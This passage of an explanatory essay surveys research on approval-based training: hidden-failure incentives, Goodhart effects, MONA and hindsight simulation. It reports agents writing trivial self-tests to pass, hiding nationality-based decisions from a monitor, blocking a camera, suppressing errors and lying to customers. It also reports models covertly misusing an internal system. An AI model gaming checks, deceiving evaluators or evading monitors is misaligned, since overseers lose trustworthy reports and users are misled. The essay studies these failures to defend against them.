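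A similar problem arises when a system learns from ratings of its answers. *What Values May an AI Learn?*, by simonskade, considers a chatbot with a component that learns to predict its reward. The component might learn to favour answers that match what the chatbot believes, but that preference weakens whenever a false answer goes undetected and earns a high rating. Favouring answers that match what the user believes is about as simple and predicts the ratings better. Similarly, predicting what people will like is simpler than predicting what they would want if they knew all the consequences, and it fits their actual ratings more closely. simonskade adds that current language models learn from human writing before they learn from ratings, which probably helps keep them mostly nice.

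### Evaluators who see part of what happened

Lang and colleagues analyse a more ordinary case than the vault, in which an agent installs software and the evaluator reads only the log. The agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure.

Some invented numbers show why hiding errors can pay. A successful installation is worth +6, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −7, because nobody repairs it. Leaving the system alone is worth 0. Half of all attempts succeed, and a success looks the same in the log either way. The true values are

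install openly: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) = +0.5

install and hide errors: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−7) = −0.5

An evaluator who thinks that an empty log has a 10% chance of concealing a failure values it at 0.1 × (−7) = −0.7. With hidden errors, the average rating is therefore

0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−0.7) = +2.65

Installing openly still gets +0.5, so training on these ratings favours hiding errors. This would change only if the evaluator thought that at least 71% of empty logs came from hidden failures.

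If the evaluator is too suspicious and assumes that a silent log means the agent did nothing, the agent may produce long logs that nobody wants, just to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting recounting the past week and leaves no time to plan the next. Their theorem covers cases where the same events always produce the same log. If the truly optimal policy doesn't get the best ratings, and training on the ratings leads to a policy that isn't optimal, then the trained policy must either make the evaluator overestimate it more than the optimal policy, or sacrifice value to be underestimated less.

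Even if developers knew exactly what the evaluator believed on seeing each log, they could only partly correct for those beliefs. For example, an evaluator might see a successful installation and think it equally likely that the agent did or didn't suppress errors. The feedback would then reveal only the average value of the two cases. If that average were 6, both cases could be worth 6, or success without suppression could be worth 1 and success with it 11. A system that learned the second pair of values would have a strong incentive to suppress errors. Lang and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity can remain even with unlimited feedback.

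They also tried the correction in four small simulations. Standard training never found the best policy, while training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the feedback would be ambiguous. In 2025, Lang and Patrick Forré showed that the model of the evaluator's beliefs doesn't have to be exact if it is flexible enough to include the true beliefs, and suggested building it from large pretrained models. That would make the correction more practical, but two outcomes that look the same to the evaluator can still be impossible to tell apart.

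### Choosing the highest-rated action

The evaluator's errors matter more when choosing among many actions than when judging one, even if its ratings are right on average. This is because an action can get the highest rating by being good or by being overrated.

Let each action's approval equal its value plus an independent error, with both drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An agent considers 100 actions and takes the one with the highest approval. Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, gives 2.5076 as the average of the largest of 100 draws from this distribution. Approval is the sum of two such draws, so its variance is 2 and its standard deviation is √2. The highest approval therefore averages

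2.5076 × √2 = 3.55

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a formula for how much of a selected score is real. With normal distributions centred on 0, the expected value is the score multiplied by

Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5

The chosen action is therefore worth 1.77 on average, and the other 1.77 is error. An agent that could choose by true value would get 2.51.

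| Actions considered | Approval of the chosen action | Its true value | Value of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 200 | 3.88 | 1.94 | 2.75 |

The evaluator is unbiased because its errors average 0 over all the actions, but the action it selects tends to be overrated. A more accurate evaluator would choose much better. If the errors had half the standard deviation, the action chosen from 100 would be worth 2.24 instead of 1.77.

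An outcome predictor has the same problem. If its estimates contain independent errors of the same size, the action with the best forecast is also worth only 1.77. Outcome prediction does better only if its errors are smaller or less extreme.

In the table, considering more actions always produces a better choice, even though half the score is error. Real systems often behave differently. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that true reward eventually fell as predicted reward kept rising, which the simple model can't explain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the same pattern when a reward model picks the best of several responses from a language model. Quality first rises with the number of responses and then falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the hacking threshold and proposes methods for stopping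 there. But developers need some measure of true reward, as well as predicted approval, to know where that point is.

Rare, very large errors can produce this rise and fall. Suppose an evaluator rates every action correctly except one in 10,000, which it overrates by 100 points. A set of 100 actions has only a 1% chance of including an overrated one, and the chosen action is worth 2.48 on average. With 10,000 actions, the chance rises to 63% and the average falls to about 1.6, even though the best action available is now worth about 3.85. This is a numerical example of Ryan Carey's earlier objection about one misjudged action in a million.

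*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a system that accepts only actions whose approval exceeds a rising threshold. Suppose the errors in approval as a measure of value are independent of value and heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large errors shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If their tails are sufficiently heavier than those of value, the expected value of an accepted action falls back to the average for all actions as the threshold rises. Selecting for approval then achieves nothing, because an extreme rating almost always reflects an extreme error. If the errors are instead sufficiently light-tailed and value has no upper limit, the expected value rises without limit.

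Developers commonly restrain the search by penalising a system for behaving differently from the model it started as. Kwa and colleagues prove that this doesn't guarantee good results when the errors in the ratings are heavy-tailed. A system can behave like the original almost all the time and very rarely produce something with an enormous, mistaken rating. Its average rating can then be arbitrarily high while its average value barely changes.

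Their experiments are more reassuring. They scored 16,000 language model responses with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. Random strings of text gave a less clear result. They conclude that the reward models they tested probably have light-tailed errors, but warn that future ones may not. The tested models were also fairly small and rated text, so the results are weak evidence about the errors people make when they approve an agent's actions.

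The assumption that errors are independent of value is also doubtful. Tampering with a camera, for example, makes an action both harmful and overrated. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, find that dependence doesn't change the basic result if both value and error have light tails. With heavy-tailed errors, they construct an example in which too much optimisation does harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes a worse case, in which the size of the extreme errors depends on an action's value. Selecting for higher scores can then push expected value down without limit, even though the average error is zero for actions of every value.

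### Does human judgement cap what agents can learn?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton say they want agents to rely much less on human ratings. They use the word "prejudgement" for what amounts to foresight approval, and argue that relying on it usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on an agent's performance, because the agent can't discover strategies that its raters don't appreciate.

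"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses the history of science to illustrate the danger of training an agent on human reasoning. An agent trained this way 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making predictions and checking them against the world. The paper's modern example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs, mostly from human mathematicians. It then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

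Silver and Sutton would replace prejudgement with "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of actions. A health assistant might earn reward when its user's sleep and resting heart rate improve. People can also supply grounded rewards, through hindsight feedback. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it tasted good, which should be more useful than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

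The ceiling is set by what people can recognise as good, which is often more than they can produce. In the calculation above, choosing from 100 actions by imperfect approval still gave a result 1.77 standard deviations better than the average action. The ceiling matters most for actions like Move 37. AlphaProof could safely go beyond its human examples because a proof checker reliably determines whether a proof is correct, but resting heart rate is a much less complete measure of whether someone's life is going well.

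Silver and Sutton recognise that no single measurement can represent everything a user wants. They propose a neural network that combines many measurements into a reward according to the user's goal. If the user says "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the combination in response. The design therefore still uses human approval, but to shape the goal rather than to rate each action.

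In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes agrees that agents which learn from experience could become extremely capable, but argues that this proposal wouldn't make them safe. An agent that cared only about fitness measurements would have a reason to force its user to exercise. Silver has suggested in an interview that an agent making too many paperclips could notice people's distress and change its goal, but an agent can also reduce signs of distress by preventing people from showing them. Byrnes compares the possible reward combinations to a 100-dimensional snake pit, and argues that a clever way of choosing between them doesn't help if they are all dangerous.

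Developers can now correct a bad reward after seeing what it leads to. Byrnes expects this to work for some time, then fail once agents can predict the correction and plan around it. He thinks today's language models are a poor guide to the agents Silver and Sutton describe, because those models get most of their behaviour from human text. His argument is about systems that learn nearly everything from rewards, and he has no experiment on such a system that is as capable as the ones he fears. He believes a safe reward function probably exists, but says nobody knows how to write it.

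Byrnes points out that DeepMind's MONA paper treats the same kind of strategy, effective but beyond human understanding, as a danger. He considers the MONA method too restrictive for the most capable systems, so he reluctantly accepts Silver and Sutton's case for long-term goals. When an agent finds actions whose consequences people don't foresee, those consequences can be harmful as well as beneficial.

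### What an outcome forecast leaves out

Even a perfect forecast of heart rate doesn't determine how much discomfort a lower heart rate is worth. Somebody has to supply the utilities, U(o), and anyone who does so in advance has to anticipate the kinds of outcome that might arise. That person can overlook one, just as an evaluator can.

A forecast also covers only what someone asked about. The vault's video predictor was excellent at predicting the camera image, but it did not predict the location of the diamond. Similarly, a firm might ask whether deleting a block of storage will cause any errors in the next 30 days. The answer "almost certainly not" could be correct even if the deletion would break a payroll run eight months later. An open question, such as what else could go wrong, may catch more, but only among the possibilities that the predictor can identify and describe.

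Even if the utilities are right and the question is broad enough, philosophers would ask whether to count an action's actual consequences or its expected ones. The actual consequences are those that follow from the action, while the expected consequences are all those that might follow, weighted by their probabilities, as in the formula for V(a).

In 1991, the philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor who has three drugs for a patient with a minor but unpleasant skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it completely. One of B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. With invented values of 90 for relief, 100 for a cure and −1,000 for death, B and C each have an expected value of

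0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −450

The doctor should choose A, even though she knows A won't have the best actual consequences. Jackson concluded that what a person ought to do depends on expected consequences. Philosophers who favour actual consequences can reply that the cure was the right choice, and that expected value is only the sensible way to decide when nobody knows which drug is the cure. Both sides agree about what the doctor should do, and an agent is in her position whenever it acts under uncertainty.

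Judging actions by their actual consequences would also make the earlier storage deletion right if nobody turned out to need the data. Psychologists call this way of judging decisions outcome bias.

Expected consequences depend on whose probabilities the forecast uses. Better evidence moves the forecast closer to what will happen, but no forecast can include effects that nobody has evidence about. In an extreme example that the philosopher James Lenman gave in 2000, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman, and one of her distant descendants is Adolf Hitler. Neither an adviser judging the act nor a model predicting its outcome could have foreseen this. A common response is that unknown benefits and harms cancel out in the expected value. Lenman doubted that this was satisfactory, since the effects that cancel may be far larger than the foreseeable ones.

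### Estimating the chance of harm

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed using an outcome predictor to estimate only how likely an action is to cause harm. A separate system would block any action whose risk was too high. In 2024, he and his colleagues set out a mathematical version in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Their predictor assigns probabilities to many theories of how the world works, based on the evidence. It then estimates an action's risk using a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic.

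The difference from ordinary expected value shows up in the storage example. Suppose the predictor gives 99% probability to a theory in which only forgotten files matter and the risk of loss is 0.1%. It gives the other 1% to a theory in which some yearly program may use the storage, with a risk of 39.1%. The average risk is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 39.1% = 0.49%

The deletion breaks even at just under 1%, so an agent that maximises expected value would go ahead. A cautious system that still considers the second theory plausible would act on 39.1% and block the deletion. By the predictor's own probabilities, blocking it would lose the firm an average gain of about $250. The designers have to decide how improbable a theory must be before the system can ignore it.

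In 2025, Bengio and a larger group included this kind of risk estimate in a design called Scientist AI. One part of the system generates theories to explain what it observes, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Neither part is meant to pursue goals of its own. The system could advise people directly or check the actions of a separate agent, which might have learned from approval or from outcomes. When used as a check, the risk estimate doesn't have to rank harmless actions, so it doesn't require a complete account of what people value.

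It does need a definition of harm. If the definition covers lost data but not lost privacy, the system will allow the agent from the earlier example to search everyone's messages before booking dinner. The mathematical guarantees also assume that the predictor's theories include the true one. If none of them includes a program that runs once a year, the estimated risk stays at 0.1% and the system lets the agent delete the payroll data.

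## Training experiments with approval given before the outcome

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned Christiano's proposal into a training method called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") and compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. MONA is a version of the myopic training that Ngo criticised. The agent learns only from the reward for each action, so any foresight has to come from the evaluator.

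MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an undesired plan earns a high total reward that depends on at least two of its actions. For example, an agent might block a camera and later exploit the blocked view. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action is enough to earn a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters its user.

The researchers expect multi-step hacks to be harder to catch than single-step ones, because there are more possible plans than possible actions, early actions can weaken the checks on later ones, and a long plan can lead to situations no human has experienced. MONA is meant for hacks that nobody notices, so nobody would think to correct the reward.

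### Looking ahead through the evaluator

At step i of a task that ends at step T, ordinary reinforcement learning teaches an agent to choose the action that maximises

r(i) + E[ γ r(i+1) + γ² r(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i) r(T) ]

whereas MONA teaches it to choose the action that maximises

r(i) + A(i)

Here r(i) is the immediate reward, E is the average over what might happen next, and γ discounts later rewards, as before. A(i) is the evaluator's foresight approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The evaluator can spend months on that estimate, commission research or listen to the agent's explanation, but must not check what the action caused.

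Both kinds of training can produce agents that carry out long plans, but in MONA an early action gets credit for later benefits only if the evaluator expected them. Even if the agent knows how to trick the evaluator later, its training doesn't reward it for preparing the trick.

Grading every step isn't enough to achieve this. In Filan's interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, says that "process supervision" now typically means rewarding individual steps while still training the agent to maximise their sum. An early action can then earn credit by making later rewards easier to get. Lindner also says that reinforcement learning from human feedback is already close to MONA, because developers typically use it to optimise a single response. MONA differs more from standard practice when an agent learns from long sequences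 of actions.

### What the agent has a reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues express the difference in Theorem 3.1, whose proof uses a diagram with arrows from each thing to whatever it directly affects. An action affects the situation that follows, which affects both the reward at that step and the next situation. An agent has an incentive to control something if it could raise its score by controlling that thing directly. This requires a path of arrows in the diagram from the action, through that thing, to a quantity the agent is maximising.

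In ordinary training, the agent maximises all future rewards. Its action affects each later situation and, through it, the reward there, so the agent has an incentive to control all those situations and rewards. In MONA, only the immediate reward r(i) and the current approval A(i) count towards the choice of action i. The action still affects later situations, but they don't affect r(i) or A(i). The agent therefore has an incentive to control only r(i), A(i) and the situation its action immediately produces.

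This leaves the agent a reason to mislead the evaluator now, by making a bad action look good. The theorem also requires the evaluator to give approval before seeing any consequences. If approval depended on a later result, an arrow would run from that result to A(i), and the agent would again have a reason to control that result.

### Tests, loans and a camera

In the main experiments, both methods used the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards influenced the training of earlier actions. The first two tasks had two steps each and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model much weaker than today's best.

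In the first task, the agent read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote the solution. Another copy of the model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The solution's score depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed, with a penalty for long code. The task represents a future in which developers rely on an agent to help measure its own work.

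After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the numbers 1 to 5 already in order. Its solution returned the list unchanged, which passed every test. The MONA agent used Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced higher measured rewards, but MONA produced better code as judged by high-quality tests that the agents never saw.

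Some invented scores show why. The reward for writing tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for code. Suppose that careful tests get a grade of 0.9 and trivial ones 0.7, and that the agent's code passes 60% of the careful tests and all the trivial ones. Leaving out the length penalty, the totals are

careful tests: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.69

trivial tests: 0.1 × 0.7 + 1.0 = 1.07

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because it also rewards the first step for the result of the second. MONA trains the first step on the grades alone, so it favours careful tests, which get a grade of 0.09, compared with 0.07 for trivial tests.

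Filan asks why the trivial tests should get a lower grade, since they are correct. If both kinds got 0.9, MONA training wouldn't favour either, and the result would depend on what the model already tended to write. Lindner thinks the grader probably also gave higher grades to broader tests, although its instructions didn't mention them. The team didn't try a grader that rewarded only correctness. Lindner considers the actual grader a fair stand-in for a person who can't evaluate tests well but would find ten identical ones odd. The approval in this experiment could therefore be crude, but it probably had to give broader tests slightly higher grades than trivial ones.

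In the second task, the agent summarised an invented loan application and then accepted or rejected it on the basis of the summary alone. The researchers didn't want nationality to affect the decision, so a monitor penalised any reference to it in the summary. But they built the data so that the decision counted as correct always matched the applicant's nationality, and matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and an incorrect one −1. An agent that relied on cash flow could therefore average

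0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The ordinary agent scored well above this, while its penalties from the monitor stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the agent's score fell sharply, which confirmed that nationality was still influencing its decisions in disguised form. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change had almost no effect on it.

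The researchers think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training, so the monitor may not have taught the ordinary agent to hide what it was doing. They once reversed the monitor's reward by mistake, so that the agent was rewarded for mentioning nationality, and it still didn't mention it.

The third task used a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the episode ended when the camera detected a box there. But the reward was +1 for each box pushed in, minus 0.01 per move, so the agent could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and eventually pushing both into the hole. The approval was calculated from how well an agent would do from each position if it followed the intended task. With this approval, an agent trained one step at a time pushed in one box, while agents whose training included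 enough later steps learned to block the camera.

Random errors in the approval made the one-step agent less reliable. Agents then had to consider more future steps to complete the task, which brought them closer to hacking. Even with large errors, the researchers could find a number of steps that gave good performance without hacking, but they had the advantage of knowing what the hack looked like. With no approval at all, agents also had to look further ahead, though they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval.

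MONA could also remove a hack that an agent had already learned, so it does more than make hacks harder to discover. When training started with an agent that always blocked the camera, the agent learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a new agent did.

### When approval depends on results

Farquhar and colleagues used the loan task to test whether an evaluator judges an action better after simulating its results. They still trained the agent one step at a time, but gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which training no longer changed. The copy made a loan decision, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary.

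Reward hacking returned, and the agent quickly learned to write summaries that let nationality influence the frozen copy's decisions, again in disguised form. Changing only the nationality on an application changed the results, as in ordinary training.

One-step training no longer protected against hacking because the approval now depended on an outcome. The frozen copy made its decision between the summary and the approval, so the agent could gain by influencing that decision. The simulation was accurate, since those summaries did lead to higher scores, but the scores rewarded decisions based on nationality, which nobody wanted. A simulation evaluated with a better reward might have been harmless, but MONA is designed for cases where nobody can be sure that the reward is right. The researchers cite this result against the hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues propose.

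The MONA team's six ways of constructing approval run roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the evaluator arrives at approval | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help if the evaluator finished the task | Rewards only actions that the evaluator could make use of | Rejects good plans that the evaluator couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | Allows plans that the evaluator can judge but couldn't produce | Misses benefits that the evaluator can't see |
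| Asks a better forecaster, such as a research team or prediction market | Recognises more good plans | The forecaster may predict a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task personally, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting reward | Uses evidence about results, and excludes hacks that the evaluator would almost never complete | The agent can steer the evaluator into completing a hack unknowingly |
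| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and judges the results | Shows the consequences of the agent's whole plan, and gives no reward for exploiting real-world features missing from the simulator | Brings back most of the incentives of ordinary training |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality and uses the final reward | Allows every strategy that ordinary training can find | Gives no protection, because it is ordinary training |

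The main experiments used the second method, which the researchers expect to be the right choice in many cases. The test with the frozen copy resembles the fourth method, with the copy taking the evaluator's place.

In the storage deletion example, the methods most likely to catch the unforeseen loss are also the ones that give an agent the most opportunity to exploit a flawed reward. With either of the first two methods, an evaluator who has never heard of the payroll program approves the deletion. A research team might find the program in the access logs. A simulation that covered a full year and included the payroll run would reveal the loss, as would waiting a year in reality.

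Filan suggests that moderately good forecasts may be the most dangerous. An evaluator who doesn't foresee the high reward from a hack has no reason to approve of the actions that prepare for it, and one who foresees both the reward and the hack will reject them. Approval goes wrong when the evaluator can predict the high reward but not that something bad will produce it. For example, if an agent sets up a company, the evaluator might correctly expect it to be profitable without foreseeing that it will make its profits dishonestly.

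Lindner agrees that this could happen, particularly with a prediction market, where some traders may recognise the hack and bet on the high reward without explaining why. He thinks it is less likely when a person imagines the consequences, because someone who can predict the result that well will usually notice how it happens. He offers no measurements of how often people notice.

### A learned model of approval

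In the camera task, DeepMind could calculate the approval exactly because it knew the best way to do the task as intended. Nobody can do this for most real tasks, so a practical version of MONA would need a learned approval model. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) built one from two simple classifiers trained on examples from earlier episodes. For each action, one classifier estimated the probability of the intended behaviour and the other estimated the probability of hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

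Heath's approval model is therefore an outcome predictor, with a utility of +1 for the intended behaviour and −1 for hacking. Unlike the frozen copy in the loan task, it assigns lower approval to hacking. But somebody had to recognise hacking in the training examples, and MONA was originally meant to avoid depending on that.

| Training | Episodes with reward hacking | Episodes with intended behaviour |
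|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval model | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data DeepMind released, and only the last comes from a new training run. That run lasted 1,536 steps. Heath's other runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, while DeepMind's lasted about a million. Most of Heath's results come from a single run of each configuration.

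The 0% in the last row is weak evidence of safety. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The table also compares this agent with an ordinary one that had about 650 times as much training, and an ordinary agent trained for only 1,536 steps might rarely have hacked either. With more training with the learned model, the agent might have learned to do the task or found a way to exploit the classifiers' errors.

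### What MONA leaves unsolved

MONA doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking. In the programming task, the agent sometimes wrote a solution that listed the expected answer to each test instead of solving the problem. The penalty for long code discouraged this. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are easier to detect and usually less harmful than multi-step ones, because designers can limit what an agent can do in one step.

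Designers have to decide how large a step should be. Lindner suggests making it as large as possible without allowing a catastrophe or a plan that people couldn't recover from. For example, an evaluator might judge a research agent's approach after an hour instead of its results after a day. A larger step gives the agent more room both to find good strategies and to deceive the evaluator.

The storage deletion is dangerous even though it takes only one step. If the evaluator thinks it is worth +449.5, MONA trains the agent to delete the data. Ordinary training might teach the agent not to delete it, if the training lasted long enough to include the payroll failure and counted the loss.

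Some mistakes matter less because the agent can undo them. In a discussion below the team's blog post, one of the researchers considers an agent booking a restaurant table. If an inattentive evaluator approves of clicking on the menu, the agent can go back at the next step, and the evaluator will probably approve of that too. The agent would be inefficient but still useful. The same researcher would let the evaluator see the immediate effect of each click, which should prevent many simple errors. Neither going back nor seeing immediate effects would help with a deletion that looks fine for months and can't be reversed.

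MONA can make an agent better than its evaluator. Suppose a Go player would have a 50% chance of winning after their usual move, but a 55% chance if someone made an unusual move for them and then handed back the game. An agent that correctly estimates both chances plays the unusual move, then repeats the comparison next turn. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent choosing actions this way does at least as well as one that imitates the player. If the approval instead reflected how well a perfect player would do after each move, the agent would play perfectly.

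Both proofs require approval to match the true expected results. A human evaluator's approval often won't, especially for actions like Move 37, the researchers' own example. Filan thinks Move 37 may not be the best example, because the commentators soon saw some sense in it, though they weren't convinced it was the best move. Other moves Go programs have invented look wrong until someone plays out the next ten moves. Filan proposes training a Go program with approval from a program that plays like a strong amateur, then measuring how far the trained program surpasses the amateur. Lindner expects the trained program would miss some exceptional moves but might still become significantly better than any human if the approval was good enough.

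The evidence is also limited because the researchers chose settings where ordinary training would produce hacks they could easily detect. In the programming task, they told the model it was a "bad programmer" and should write incorrect solutions, because it was otherwise too good to improve much. Lindner says the team began with more realistic tasks but had trouble getting language models to learn over many steps, even with ordinary reinforcement learning. He expected this to be easier by 2025, and considers realistic demonstrations the most important next step.

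Even perfect one-step training wouldn't guarantee that an agent never hacks in several steps. Each action leading to a hack might happen to look best to the evaluator. An agent might also acquire goals that its training didn't reward, and take a single action that commits its future self to pursuing them. Farquhar and colleagues credit this concern largely to Ngo's arguments against myopic training. They take it seriously but don't consider the outcome inevitable.

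In 2025, the team advised against using MONA on current systems, because developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct it. They expected MONA to become necessary when important hacks went unnoticed or corrections stopped working. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) reports that exploits now take more steps and are more complex. In one case, OpenAI's models misused an internal software system for more than two months before a crash in July 2026 exposed the misuse. OpenAI fixed the flaws and continued training, but within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system.

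Those models were cooperating with each other, whereas MONA's theorem is about a single agent preparing for its own later steps. Farquhar and colleagues did run an experiment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent this. The ordinary agents sometimes experimented with cooperation but always went back to competing. Agents trained with MONA also ended up competing, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA would have prevented cooperation.

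## Training experiments with feedback given after the outcome

In January 2025, Liang and colleagues at Princeton proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which the evaluator sees a simulated result of an action before rating it. In MONA, which appeared the same month, the evaluator has to rate an action before seeing what it causes.

RLHS was designed for AI systems that give advice. A user talks to an assistant and then makes a decision alone, so the value of the advice depends on how that decision turns out. If a company asks for a rating as soon as the conversation ends, the rating depends on the user's forecast of the result, and the assistant has just influenced that forecast.

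### Two ways to value a conversation

Let s be a possible state of the world, such as which television in a shop has which features. Let z be the user's state of mind when the conversation ends, and EU(s, z) the utility the user can expect if s is true. Liang and colleagues define two values, which for a finite number of states are

foresight value = Σ b(s | z) EU(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) EU(s, z)

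Here b(s | z) is the probability the user assigns to s after the conversation, and w(s) is the probability a world model assigns to it. The designers keep the conversation out of the world model's input, so the assistant's words can't change w. z still appears in EU because the words can change what the user decides to do, as advice is meant to. But in the foresight value, the words also change how well the user expects the decision to turn out.

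Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop sells only 4K sets. A purchase that meets the need is worth 1, one that doesn't is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. An honest assistant says that no set qualifies, the customer leaves, and both values are 0. A dishonest one claims that a set has 8K resolution. The customer buys it, 90% sure that the claim is true. The values are then

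foresight: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = +0.8

hindsight: 0 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = −1

Training on foresight ratings therefore favours the lie, and training on hindsight ratings favours honesty.

Training can still favor honesty when the world model is imperfect. If the model wrongly gave the set a 30% chance of having 8K resolution, the lie would score 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is still worse than honesty, and the assistant couldn't raise the 30% by changing its wording. But if the model put the chance at 60%, the lie would score +0.2 and training would reward it. Keeping the world model separate removes the assistant's incentive to distort the forecast, but it doesn't correct a forecast that was already wrong.

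### How far ahead the evaluator has to see

Liang and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much of the future an evaluator needs to see. They assume that the reward at each step stays within fixed limits and that later rewards count for less, by a factor γ per step. They also assume that the evaluator compares two outcomes and prefers the first with probability

σ(β × difference in total reward)

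where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, and β measures how reliably the evaluator picks the better outcome. With β = 1 and a difference of 1, the evaluator picks the better one 73% of the time.

If the evaluator sees only N steps past the end of the conversation, the difference they judge can be wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

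With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, this limit is 18 for ordinary immediate feedback, which the researchers classify as N = 0. It falls to 2.2 when N is 20 and 0.09 when N is 50, so an evaluator who sees far enough ahead will choose almost as if they had seen everything.

The theorem does not account for errors in the simulated outcomes. It also assumes that the evaluator's choice depends only on rewards, but in RLHS the evaluator remembers the conversation and may rate an assistant higher for being charming. A simulation that stops too early still misses late harms such as the payroll failure.

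### Simulated customers

The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In each case the customer chose among three options, each with a price and eight features, and only the assistant could see the features. Some features were marked as unspecified, so even the assistant didn't always know them.

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 comparisons for each kind of advice. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, made the comparisons by simulating a customer who visited two shops, decided what to buy in each and said which had given better service. The simulated customer gave immediate feedback without learning how the purchases turned out, and hindsight feedback after learning whether they met its requirement. In the main experiments, the larger model also simulated the outcomes.

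The researchers measured true utility on a scale from −1 to 1. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that failed the requirement scored −1. For a purchase that met the requirement, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who paid $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest one cost $1,438 would score 0.77. The researchers rescaled satisfaction ratings from the original 1 to 5 to the range −1 to 1.

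In the shopping task, immediate feedback made satisfaction rise during training while true utility fell below zero. The average customer would have done better to buy nothing. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction and utility both rose. The final results for Llama-2-7B were:

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Simulated hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
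| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Simulated hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Hindsight simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

PPO trains the assistant to raise the output of a reward model, while DPO trains it directly on the comparisons. Immediate feedback did more damage with PPO, which relies on an approval predictor. Training Llama-3-8B on restaurants and courses produced the same pattern. Immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered utility, while hindsight feedback improved utility.

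Encouragingly, the last row of the table shows that a 7-billion-parameter model could simulate outcomes well enough to improve its own advice. A follow-up study, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), helps explain why. It tested assistants trained on immediate feedback in 3,600 shopping scenarios. When Llama-3-8B had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed the product had that feature 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterward. When its information showed that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

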